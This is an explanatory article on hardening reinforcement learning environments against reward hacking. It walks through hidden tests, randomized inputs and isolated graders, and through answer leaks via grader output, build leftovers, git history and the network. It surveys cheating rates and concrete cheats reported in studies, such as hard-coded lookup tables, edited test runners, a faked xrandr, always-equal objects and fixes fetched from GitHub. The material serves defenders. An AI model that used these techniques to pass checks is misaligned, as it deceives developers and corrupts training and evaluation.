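# Hardening Reinforcement Learning Environments Against Reward Hacking: Hidden Tests, Randomized Inputs and Fuzzing

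## How a training environment pays a model, and how the payment goes wrong

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models rely on it for programming and other work that a computer can check, because an automatic check is practical to repeat over a very large number of attempts. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task, by passing the check in a way that the task's author did not intend.

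Hardening means changing tasks and their checks so that such routes no longer earn reward. Developers hide tests from the model, use unpredictable test inputs, and put barriers between the model and the program that scores it. They also use fuzzing, which means automatically generating many inputs to look for one that makes a program misbehave.

### From an attempt to a reward

Researchers call the model under training the policy because it chooses the actions. An environment is a task together with its files, tools and scoring program. One complete attempt at the task is a rollout. In a programming task, a rollout might consist of reading some files, writing code, running it, fixing an error and submitting the result. The scoring program, called the grader or, in many papers, the "verifier", turns the finished attempt into a number, the reward. For code, the reward is often 1 if every test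 passes and 0 otherwise.

Then comes the update. In a common version, the training procedure collects several rollouts of the same task, compares each reward with the average, and shifts the policy's parameters a little. Actions from above-average rollouts become more probable and actions from below-average ones less so. In symbols, each rollout moves the parameters θ by an amount proportional to

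(R − b) · ∇ log π(rollout)

where R is the rollout's reward, b is the average reward, and π(rollout) is the probability that the policy produces that rollout. The gradient term, ∇ log π, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the rollout more probable. The factor in front sets the size of the step, and reverses it when the reward is below average.

The grader's findings enter this formula only through R, so a rollout that solved the task and one that fooled the check both have R = 1 and get the same weight. Suppose the policy works honestly in 95% of rollouts and cheats in 5%, and that honest attempts pass 60% of the time while cheating always passes. The average reward is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.62. Cheating rollouts score 0.38 above that average, while honest ones average 0.60, slightly below it. Training therefore pushes the policy towards cheating and, on balance,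 away from honest work, even though most honest attempts pass.

Rogero (2026) calls it "almost tautologically true" that successful cheating during training strengthens the tendency to cheat, in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For this to happen, the cheat must appear in some rollout, since the update can only reinforce what the policy has done, and it must earn more reward than the alternative. If honest attempts at a task always pass, every reward equals the average and the update reinforces nothing. Task difficulty therefore matters. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes did so on harder variants.

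A model can do all of this without intending anything. Similarly, NIST, the US standards agency, said in 2025 that a model cheats on an evaluation if its solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. The model's own intent matters later, because models that learn to reward hack in training can go on to misbehave in other ways.

### A sorting function and five tests

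A small example is enough to show the main routes. The policy must write a function, `sort_numbers`, that takes a list of numbers and returns it in ascending order. It works in a sandbox, an isolated computer set aside for the rollout, and saves its code in a file called `solution.py`. The grader is a script in the same folder, `run_tests.py`, which calls the function on five inputs, compares the outputs with the expected ones, and pays 1 if all five match. The policy can read all five tests:

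```
sort_numbers([3, 1, 2])    should return  [1, 2, 3]
sort_numbers([])           should return  []
sort_numbers([7])          should return  [7]
sort_numbers([2, 2, 1])    should return  [1, 2, 2]
sort_numbers([0, -5, 4])   should return  [-5, 0, 4]
```

Any current model can sort a list, so in practice this task would put almost no pressure on a policy to cheat. A hard task with the same layout would put much more pressure on it.

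One way to cheat is to write the answers into the function:

```python
def sort_numbers(xs):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): [1, 2, 3],
               (2, 2, 1): [1, 2, 2],
               (0, -5, 4): [-5, 0, 4]}
    return answers.get(tuple(xs), xs)
```

The function looks up the answers for three of the test inputs and returns any other input unchanged, which is correct for the empty list and the one-number list. It passes all five tests and earns the full reward, but given `[9, 8]`, it wrongly returns `[9, 8]`. Writing a solution that gives right answers only on known or guessed test inputs is called special-casing. Rogero lists it among the things AI agents now often do.

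A policy can also find answers left in the environment. Suppose the environment's builder stored the expected outputs in a file, `answers.json`, and forgot to remove it. The policy can then write a function that opens the file and returns the matching entry. While all five tests are readable, this has no advantage over hard-coding the answers. If the developer hides the tests, though, the policy can still get the expected outputs from the file. Leakage is the general term for answers or hidden tests reaching the policy through files, feedback, the network or memory. In its work on evaluations, NIST uses "solution contamination" for a related idea, an agent solving a task with information that would not be available in the realistic setting. Its example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks agents to fix bugs in real software projects. Some agents searched a project's version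 history and found information about the later state of the code.

The remaining route is tampering, which means changing the grader, or something the grader relies on, instead of improving the solution. `run_tests.py` counts the tests that pass, and the policy has permission to edit files in the folder. It changes one line so that the count is always five, after which `sort_numbers` can be empty. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has seen both tampering and leakage. In a description that NIST quotes, METR says models raised their scores by "modifying the tests or scoring code" and by obtaining an existing answer that the grader used to check their work.

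Each of the main hardening techniques addresses a different route. Hidden tests counter special-casing: if the policy cannot read the grader's tests, a table of stored answers fails on the first unfamiliar list. Randomized inputs counter leaked answers as well as hard-coding. The grader generates a new list at grading time and computes the correct output with a trusted reference solution, so there are no answers to store in `answers.json` beforehand. Isolating the grader counters tampering. If a separate machine takes only `solution.py` from the sandbox and runs its own copy of the tests, editing `run_tests.py` has no effect.

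These defences cannot replace one another. A policy that controls the test runner passes hidden and random tests as easily as visible ones, and a perfectly isolated grader with five visible tests still gives the lookup table full reward. A leaked reference solution is worse than a leaked list of answers, because a copy of it sorts every list correctly, including random ones. The grader then rewards a correct function that the policy did not write, and the only way to prevent this is to block the policy's access to the solution file.

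### Where the idea comes from

Reward hacking is older than language models that write code. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, devotes a section to it. The section opens with an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function, a bug in which data spills past the memory set aside for it. To the agent, this is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works". In another example, a game-playing agent tampers with the sensor that counts the score. The paper also gives a reason to expect more reward hacking as systems grow. A more complex agent has more strategies available, so at least one of them is more likely to be a workable hack, just as a larger program is more likely to contain bugs.

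*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that such cases share general causes, such as rewards based on a partial view of the goal. It therefore considers general remedies worth looking for, rather than treating each case as a one-off mistake to be fixed by writing a better reward. It sketches ten such remedies, two of which are early forms of hardening.

"Adversarial blinding" would use training techniques to stop an agent from understanding some part of its environment, in particular how its reward is generated. The paper calls this "cross-validation for agents", after the practice of testing a statistical model on data held back from its training. Hidden tests are a cruder way to keep information from the agent. Adversarial blinding would make the agent unable to represent the information, or at least penalise it for doing so. With hidden tests, the developer keeps the test file where the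 agent can't read it, which is far easier but still lets the agent guess what the tests check.

Most of the rest falls under "careful engineering", which includes formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), practical testing of parts of the system, perhaps with help from other machine learning systems, and a sandbox that separates the agent from its reward signal. The paper notes that one "cannot expect this to catch every possible bug".

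OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) gave the field its best-known example of reward hacking. It describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

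DeepMind (2020) later attributed the boat's behaviour to badly designed reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps to help it learn. The targets in the lagoon gave the boat a reward on every lap. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that each position on the course has a value Φ and a move from s to s′ is rewarded with Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If we ignore the discounting of later rewards, the shaping rewards sum to zero around any closed loop, so a boat that circles back to where it started gains nothing.

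The boat collected a badly specified reward exactly as written, without reading an answer file or changing the score counter. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues, separates such "reward gaming", in which the reward function rewards undesired behaviour, from "reward tampering", in which the agent bypasses or changes the process that produces the reward. Special-casing is gaming, and editing the test runner is tampering. The paper argues that gaming can be solved in principle by improving the reward, but calls whether this can succeed in practice "arguably one of the biggest open questions". It was discussing reward models, which are learned from human judgements and have no exact standard to be checked against. The problem is easier for a sorting task, because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is and the grader's only fault is that it checks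 five lists out of infinitely many.

### How often current agents cheat

At the start of December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rates, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and four open-weight models in 16.6% to 44.1%.

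These numbers are very uncertain. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order among the best few models means little, though errors of that size can't explain the difference between 4% and 60%. The benchmark also counts misbehavior other than fooling a grader. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The figures also come from finished models, so they measure how readily a model cheats when it has the opportunity, but are little evidence of how many such opportunities its training environments had.

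The behaviour is also common in other measurements, which define it differently. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke its rules. It treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that read the transcripts may have missed cases. An experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is closest to the sorting example. Agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work.

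Asking a model not to cheat is an obvious alternative to hardening, but it had little effect in 2025. Rogero reproduces a METR table in which the original prompt led to reward hacking 80% of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. The rate was 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, and no wording in the table brought it below 70%. The low rates of the best models in Gray Swan's tests suggest that developers have since made progress in reducing models' tendency to reward hack, but a model still in training may not yet show that improvement.

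Cheating can also be hard to see in the scores. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how its researchers caught OpenAI's o3 model cheating. On one set of tasks, where scores had room to rise, they read the runs with unusually high scores by hand. They then read every run in the three groups of tasks where this exposed cheating, and found many more attempts, a good number of which had failed. This method didn't work on another set, where many tasks were pass/fail and no score could exceed 1, so METR had a second model read the outputs and report suspected cheating, which produced many false alarms. The sorting task has the same kind of reward, since the lookup table and a real sorting function both score 1.

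## Hidden test sets: how they work and what they catch

The lookup table in the sorting example earns full reward because it stores the five lists the grader uses. A developer can prevent this by also grading on tests the policy doesn't see.

Suppose `sort_numbers` has ten tests. Five go into the sandbox as before, so the policy can run them, find its mistakes and learn what format the grader expects. The other five stay on a machine the policy cannot reach. When the policy submits, the grader copies `solution.py` to a clean machine, adds the hidden tests, runs all ten and sends back a single number.

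The grader should return only the score. Many test scripts print each failing input next to its expected output, which helps a programmer but would let the policy add the pair to its lookup table and submit again. Over many attempts, the policy can still learn a little about the hidden tests from the score alone.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, writes the hidden tests to a new file after the agent has finished. A submission that copies answers from the visible test file therefore has none to copy for the new inputs. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) keeps the grader outside the sandbox. The grader reads only the agent's output folder and recomputes the right answers on hidden data.

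### The visible-hidden gap

Let v be the share of submissions that pass every visible test, meaning every test the policy can read, and h the share that also pass every hidden test. The visible-hidden gap, v − h, is the share that pass every visible test but fail at least one hidden test.

Suppose that of 100 submissions for the sorting task, 60 sort correctly, 15 are lookup tables, 20 fail a visible test, and 5 sort the numbers as text, which puts 10 before 9. JavaScript's built-in sort does this by default. Text order is correct for all five visible lists, which contain only single digits and one negative number, so v is 80%. If the hidden tests include `[9, 8]`, which the lookup tables fail, and `[10, 9]`, which the text sorts fail, h is 60%.

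Special-casing accounts for 15 points of the 20-point gap between the visible and hidden test pass rates, and an honest mistake accounts for the other five. A developer can't distinguish the two causes using the pass rates alone. The gap also doesn't include any cheat that passes the hidden tests.

How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the result. One option is to include the hidden tests in the reward. The table below shows each rollout's push, R − b, under the update rule given earlier.

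| Submission | Number | R − b, visible tests only | R − b, visible and hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sort | 60 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| Lookup table | 15 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| Sorts as text | 5 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| Fails a visible test | 20 | −0.80 | −0.60 |

Adding the hidden tests makes training discourage both the lookup table and the text sort, which it previously reinforced. A reward doesn't have to distinguish cheating from error, because both functions are wrong.

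The other option is to leave the reward unchanged and use the hidden tests only to detect reward hacking. It then matters a good deal whether a failure is a hack or an honest mistake, because a quarter of the submissions the tests flag are honest mistakes. The reason to accept these false positives is that tests used in the reward stop being an independent measure, since training selects for whatever passes them. A developer who wants both a better reward and an independent measurement needs a separate set of tests that is never used in the reward.

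### Hidden tests against other detectors

*EvilGenie* compares hidden tests directly with other detectors. It uses 154 of the harder problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each problem, the researchers held back a random 30% of the tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. The agent then had ten minutes to work in a folder where it could read, edit and run everything, including the remaining tests and the script that runs them. The researchers tested three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

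The researchers ran two more detectors on the same submissions. One recorded any change to the test files. The other, a language model judge, read the problem and the final code and classified the solution as a reward hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. A heuristic here means a structured shortcut that works on many inputs without solving the problem, such as returning 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

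Fourteen submissions passed every visible test and failed a hidden one. Nine of the 154 problems turned out to have faulty tests, so it helps to count those separately:

| What the submission was | 145 sound problems | 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hack | 2 | 5 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 0 |
| Honest but too slow, or missed an edge case | 4 | 0 |

Two of the nine alarms on the sound problems were reward hacks in the strict sense, or five if heuristics count. The other four were honest submissions that each failed exactly one hidden test. A developer could cut false alarms by requiring two failures, but might then miss a cheat that fails only one.

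Tracking file changes produced mostly false alarms. Gemini deleted the test script at least five times, apparently to tidy up after passing, and its solutions were correct. Once it edited the script to remove the time limit, a kind of tampering that hidden tests would not detect, but the solution it submitted also passed the original script.

The GPT-5 judge did best. On sound problems it raised one false alarm and, as far as Gabor and colleagues know, missed no hacks. However, people reviewed the 27 flagged problems and only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that every detector missed would probably not show up in the count. The judge did well enough that the researchers dropped hidden tests when they moved on to newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the comparison between detectors covers only agents from 2025.

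These results look better for hidden tests as a reward than as a measure of how often a model tries to cheat. On the sound problems, no submission with hard-coded answers passed the hidden tests. Most of Claude's hard-coding attempts failed even the visible tests. Those attempts matter when counting cheating, but they earn nothing under either reward. Hidden tests also cost less to run than a judge, and misleading code comments don't affect them.

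### Wrong work that passes

Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed all the tests, visible and hidden, without solving the problem in general. Gabor and colleagues blame a poor spread of test cases in the original problem. The hidden tests were drawn at random from the same collection, so they had the same gaps.

If a wrong solution gives the right answer on a share a of the inputs that the hidden tests sample, it passes k independent tests with probability a^k. For example, if 0 is the right answer 90% of the time, a solution that always returns 0 passes ten hidden tests with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. Getting that below 5% takes 29 tests sampled the same way, but one test is enough if the developer picks an input where the answer isn't 0.

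The sorting task works the same way. If the hidden lists contain only single digits and at most one negative number, like the visible ones, the text sort passes all of them, however many there are. The best tests to hide are those on which a plausible wrong solution gives a different output from a correct one. Drawing fresh inputs at grading time provides many more inputs, but does not by itself ensure that they expose wrong solutions.

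A check can also be weak because it tests for a sign of success rather than success itself. Thaman describes a task in which an agent had to prepare data, train a small model and report its accuracy. The agent could read a checking script, which required only that the report contain three numbers under the right names and that a model file exist. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script, made up plausible numbers, saved an empty model file and passed the check. The hidden grader caught this by recomputing the results on data held back from the agent.

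Hiding a check achieves little if the check is as shallow as that script. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three strong models to pass tasks without solving them. The models saw the task description but not the grader's code. They succeeded on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) from five command-line benchmarks. A language model separated cheats from real solutions, and the researchers found no errors when they checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand.

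One of those tasks asks for a virtual display that supports three screen sizes and requires a program called `xrandr` to report all three. One agent replaced `xrandr` with a script that prints the three sizes. Another built empty software packages with the names of the required drivers, so the system listed them as installed. A third started a dummy process that looked like the display server. None of them needed to see the tests, because the task description made it fairly clear what a test would check. The 16% is the share of tasks that a model can cheat on when it tries to, so it is a poor guide to how often a model would try unprompted. It is probably also too low, since three models with limited attempts won't have found every exploit.

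### Taking the tests away

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, varied access to the tests directly, using tasks that nobody can pass honestly. They started from 103 LiveCodeBench problems and 349 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and had a model alter the tests to contradict the task description. In one version, the model changes a single expected value, for example from 2 to 3. In the other, it keeps the original check and adds one that contradicts it. The researchers instructed agents to follow the description, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, so any pass counts as cheating without anyone having to judge intent.

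With full access to the tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory checks, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with one changed value. Some agents edited the tests and others special-cased them. More inventive agents counted how many times the test had called a function, so that the same input could give two different outputs, or returned an object that compares as equal to anything.

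Hiding the tests cut successful cheating on the SWE-bench tasks to near zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only tests were a compromise. Agents could see the tests, but the grader restored the originals before scoring, so editing them no longer worked. Scores on the solvable tasks recovered. The change helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Agents could still cheat by special-casing or by using objects that compare equal to anything.

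The near-zero figure somewhat overstates how well hidden tests work. An agent can hardly match an arbitrary wrong value it has never seen, so hiding the tests in this benchmark removes nearly every way to pass. On an ordinary task, the hidden tests check for correct behaviour, and an agent can often guess what they will check, as the fake `xrandr` shows. The fall in honest scores is more likely to carry over to real training environments, and is a good reason to keep some tests visible.

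*ImpossibleBench* also qualifies two other findings. Instructions reduced cheating far more than in METR's tests, where asking o3 not to cheat had little effect. The strictest wording, which told agents to stop and report flawed tests, cut GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory contest problems from above 85% to 1%, though o3 still cheated 33% of the time. Model judges also did worse on this benchmark than on *EvilGenie*. Claude judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where a change can span several files and an agent may offer a plausible excuse such as backward compatibility. Judges outperformed hidden tests on short contest programs, but they may not do so in a large codebase.

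### Tests that require what the task never stated

Part of the drop in honest scores surely comes from lost feedback, since an agent can't debug against tests it can't run. Another likely cause is that tests often require things the description leaves out.

Suppose one hidden test for `sort_numbers` checks that the function leaves the original list unchanged, but the task only says to return the numbers in ascending order. A function that sorts the original list in place and returns it follows the task but fails the test. If the test had been visible, the policy would have read the requirement and met it. If half of the sixty correct submissions work this way, h drops from 60% to 30% and the visible-hidden gap grows from 20 points to 50, with no extra cheating. If the test is used as a reward, it pushes the policy away from half of its correct solutions.

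Nine of the problems in *EvilGenie* are faulty. In some, several answers are valid but the grader accepts only one. In others, a test breaks the rules stated in the problem. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. On the sound problems, their rates were 0.7%, 2.1% and zero, respectively. Each agent also had one reward hack on a faulty problem that passed all the hidden tests. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the difference is very large. The obvious explanation is that on some of these problems a correct program has almost no chance of passing unless it copies the expected outputs.

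Models may also be more likely to cheat when their answer seems to solve the task. GPT-5 gamed the tests on 44% of these nine problems and Claude Sonnet 4 on 33%, compared with roughly 0% and 5% on *ImpossibleBench*'s altered contest problems in a similar set-up. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to hard-code an alternative correct answer than a wrong one.

Before using hidden tests as a reward, a developer can run several independently written correct solutions through them and look at any that fail. One reference solution isn't enough. Zhong, Segal and colleagues had a model tighten the graders for a set of graphics-chip programming tasks, and they used a single reference solution to confirm that legitimate work still passed. The new graders blocked a standard way of loading custom code, but the check missed this because the reference solution didn't load code that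 way.

Giving the policy a way to report a bad task can also reduce cheating. When *ImpossibleBench* agents could stop and request human attention, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. This would be awkward to use in training. The policy would have no reason to report a bad task if only cheating earned a reward, but if reports were also rewarded on sound tasks, it could use them to avoid hard ones.

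### Rates in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has used hidden tests to measure its own models and publishes results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany each release. Gabor and colleagues quote the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a set of coding tasks prone to reward hacking, the older Claude Sonnet 4 failed hidden tests 5% of the time, and a classifier flagged 14% of its runs. Both figures were 1% for Sonnet 4.5. It is unclear whether the 5% is a share of all runs or only of those that passed the visible tests, and the choice of denominator can double the rate. In *EvilGenie*, the submissions from Sonnet 4 that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one made up 4.2% of all its submissions on sound problems and 8.7% of those that passed the visible tests. A third of the submissions that failed only hidden tests were honest attempts.

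Most figures for 2026 models measure something different from Sonnet 4.5's 1% and aren't comparable with it. *Section 4a*, a web summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports hack rates on impossible coding problems, which a model can't pass honestly. Mythos Preview's rate was 37.5%, or 20.0% with a prompt against hacking. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

Measurements of this kind may also be getting less reliable. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task built to tempt models into cheating and added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, but it suggests that a low cheating rate on an obvious test may not carry over to other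 settings.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, avoids part of this problem by counting cheating during training. Its classifier looks for episodes in which the model tries to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. On a large family of coding environments, it found cheating that earned reward in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, against 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. It flagged attempts far more often, in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model in the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent of those models. The classifier's definition excludes a lookup table built from the visible tests, but it includes a copied reference solution, which leaves no gap between visible and hidden test scores.

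## How hidden answers reach the model anyway

Hidden tests help only while the model can't reach the answers. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026), a November report from the company General Reasoning, gives the fullest public account of trying to keep answers hidden during a real training run. The company trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments, most of them its own and the rest public. In most rollouts, several copies of the model worked as a team and shared one sandbox and one reward.

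General Reasoning audited rollouts throughout the run and merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories. Some of these fixes repaired crashes or broken tasks. The most widespread problem, found in 60 environments, was that the environment returned some form of the reference answer to the model. Another category covers 14 environments where the model could recover solutions from files, version history or the network, or where the grader trusted something the model could change. These counts don't show how often the model exploited the problems.

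### Answers in the grader's replies

Most of the 60 leaks came through text the software sent back to the model. This text could be feedback on a submission, metadata attached to a tool's result, or an error message meant to help the model try again.

Suppose the grader for `sort_numbers` produces a record with the score and, for the developer's logs, the expected output of each hidden test. If the software between the grader and the model converts the whole record to text, the model receives the expected outputs too. Error messages can also reveal expected outputs. If the submitted function returns nothing and the grader crashes while comparing, the error message may be "expected [8, 9], got None".

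Even partial information about hidden tests is useful to a policy. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) is a large collection of programming tasks built automatically from real software projects. When General Reasoning trained on it, the policy received the name and status of every hidden test after each failed submission. A name like `test_input_list_unchanged` would reveal the unstated requirement in the earlier sorting example.

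The fix was to report only whether the submission was correct, its score and simple counts.

### Copies left in the sandbox

Several of General Reasoning's environments kept the hidden tests where the model could find them. They now copy the tests into a random directory when the model submits and delete them afterwards.

Files left over from building a project are easier to overlook. A developer often checks a task by applying the reference fix, building the project and confirming that the tests pass. Undoing the fix in the source code doesn't remove everything the build produced. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on training its MiMo models, describes removing build logs, grader outputs, leftover patches, and the project's generated binaries and bytecode. Bytecode, a compiled form of a program, can reveal much of the original source. Xiaomi also cleaned caches outside the project's folder,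 but kept third-party libraries because the model needs them to rebuild the project offline.

*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models used such leftovers. In one task, the model found a working implementation in `build/lib`, where Python's packaging tools put a copy of the source, and copied it into place. In another, it recovered the missing code from a parallel source directory and then dealt with the resulting import errors. The researchers removed build products, parallel directories and installed copies of the target project.

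A leftover can also show that an answer exists without containing the answer. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program. The sandbox image was newer than the fix, so when the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, it got a clue that someone had already fixed the bug.

### Fixes in the version history

Many programming tasks come from real bugs in projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The developer restores a project to the version just before a fix and asks the model to repair the bug. The project's version history usually still contains the fix. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* explains that unless the developer cleans this history, it runs up to the day someone copied the project. An agent can search it for the commit, or saved version, that contains the fix.

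General Reasoning found this problem in SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, two public task collections, where `git log --all` listed commits made after the starting point. In 519 of 2,698 coding tasks that Xiaomi had released (19%), the implementation was still on the project's main branch. SWE-smith, another public collection, added each bug as an uncommitted change to working code, so one command displayed the bug and another undid it.

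Deleting the later branches doesn't solve this, as Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?*. A git branch is only a named pointer to a commit, so deleting it leaves the commit in storage, where `git fsck` can still list it. Git eventually removes commits that no pointer leads to, but by default it waits for a grace period. It also keeps any commit that appears in the reflog, a record of where each pointer used to be. A developer therefore has to clear the later branches, tags and reflog entries and then force an immediate clean-up, or build a new repository that never held the later commits. General Reasoning rebuilt its repositories so that no commit, pointer or reflog entry led past the starting point.

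Sometimes the earlier commit history also contains the answer. In *AuraForge* (2026), a model must write a feature that the researchers have removed from a project. Such a feature usually develops over many commits, and agents kept exploiting the history even after the researchers hid the commits that contained the reference implementation. The researchers then replaced the whole history with a single commit.

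Reducing the history to a single commit can cause problems, because some projects derive their version number from tags in the history. *One to More, More to One* (2026) therefore keeps the tags from before the starting point, and discards any rollout in which the clean-up failed. *LEGO-RL* (2026) gives the model a single commit and restores the full history only for grading.

Before LEGO-RL added its defences, agents read git history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases. AuraForge ran a larger test of 26 combinations of agent software and model, with the git history in place and the network open. Although the prompt explicitly prohibited it, the agents retrieved the reference implementation in 16% of 5,174 runs, mostly from git history. For one model the rate was 40%.

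Xiaomi's report says that its engineers removed later commits from every task and that an attack agent searched the environments until it found no more exploits. Those claims are hard to reconcile with 519 leaking tasks. One possible explanation is that Xiaomi packaged the released tasks separately from the ones it trained on. In any case, a developer who adopts a public environment should check it again.

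### From the history to the network

After General Reasoning scrubbed the history, many agents used the network to get answers instead. In one audit of OpenSWE, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or the fix from GitHub. Those 24 averaged a reward of 0.58, against 0.05 for the other 42, and earned about 87% of the total reward. The average over all 66 was 0.24. If all 66 had been attempts at one task, the update would have reinforced fetching with an average weight of +0.34 and discouraged everything else with an average weight of −0.19. In SWE-rebench V2, network fetches accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores.

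The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the same shift in a separate training run. The developers had removed the branches, the tags and the links to the original project. Later in training, the model tried to reconnect the project to GitHub or download its history with other tools.

Xiaomi's report gives five examples of how its models looked for existing fixes:

| What the model did | Example |
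|---|---|
| Installed a newer release and read it | Installed pytest 5.4.3 and inspected its source |
| Downloaded a file from the current project | Fetched Astropy's `core.py` |
| Copied the whole current project | Cloned Matplotlib and read `axis.py` |
| Looked up the discussion of the bug | Read the change history of a Django ticket |
| Checked whether a newer release existed | Listed the available versions of Sphinx |

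Blocking GitHub would stop only some of these. Installing pytest and listing Sphinx versions both use a package registry, which developers often leave open so that a model can install libraries.

Looking for a fix doesn't always help an agent succeed. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reviewed agents' behaviour on software tasks and found history mining in 21% of attempts and external lookups in 7%. Attempts with history mining succeeded 56.6% of the time, 3.4 points below the baseline, and those with lookups succeeded 61.7% of the time, 1.7 points above it. The correlation with success was close to zero for both. Two likely reasons are that models search more when a task is going badly and that searches often find nothing. The OpenSWE sessions that earned 0.58, by contrast, had obtained the project or the fix. Counting suspicious commands can therefore greatly overstate how much reward comes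 from leaks, so developers who want to measure it should count successful retrievals.

A model can also move from one source to another within a single attempt. Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks from Linux and two other large projects, three times each, in a sandbox with no network, no later commits and no spare copies of the source. Nearly all the models still looked for the answer. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, working on a timing bug in Linux, reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the repository. It searched the project's remote branch and then its unreachable commits, tried to contact the Linux project's server, and looked across the disk for another copy of the source. When all of this failed, it settled for its own plan.

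Gui argues that models learned this in training environments that leaked answers. That fits the OpenSWE figures, but the experiment didn't test it. The experiment also counts attempts broadly, including commands such as listing the installed libraries, which an honest programmer might well run.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Gui recorded only one suspicious pattern for it, in a task where inspecting installed packages was reasonable, and concluded that Anthropic had resolved earlier problems. But Cursor's audit found that, with web access, Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting found the published fix online in 57% of the runs and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the git history. The studies used different tasks, instructions and effort settings, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but good behaviour in a sealed sandbox is weak evidence of how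 a model behaves with an open network.

In the most serious known case, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July, models under evaluation tried to get a benchmark's solutions from the servers of another company, Hugging Face. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the models seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer.

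A developer can also tell the model not to look up the answer. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) tested three open-weight models and found that an explicit instruction to write an original solution greatly reduced this behaviour, with little loss of ability. But AuraForge's 16% was measured with a ban in the prompt, so a substantial amount can remain. Training may also weaken the instruction's effect, because it rewards every retrieved solution that passes the tests unnoticed. *Shortcutting the Fix* treats instructions as a complement to a properly isolated sandbox, not a replacement for one.

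### Rules for individual requests

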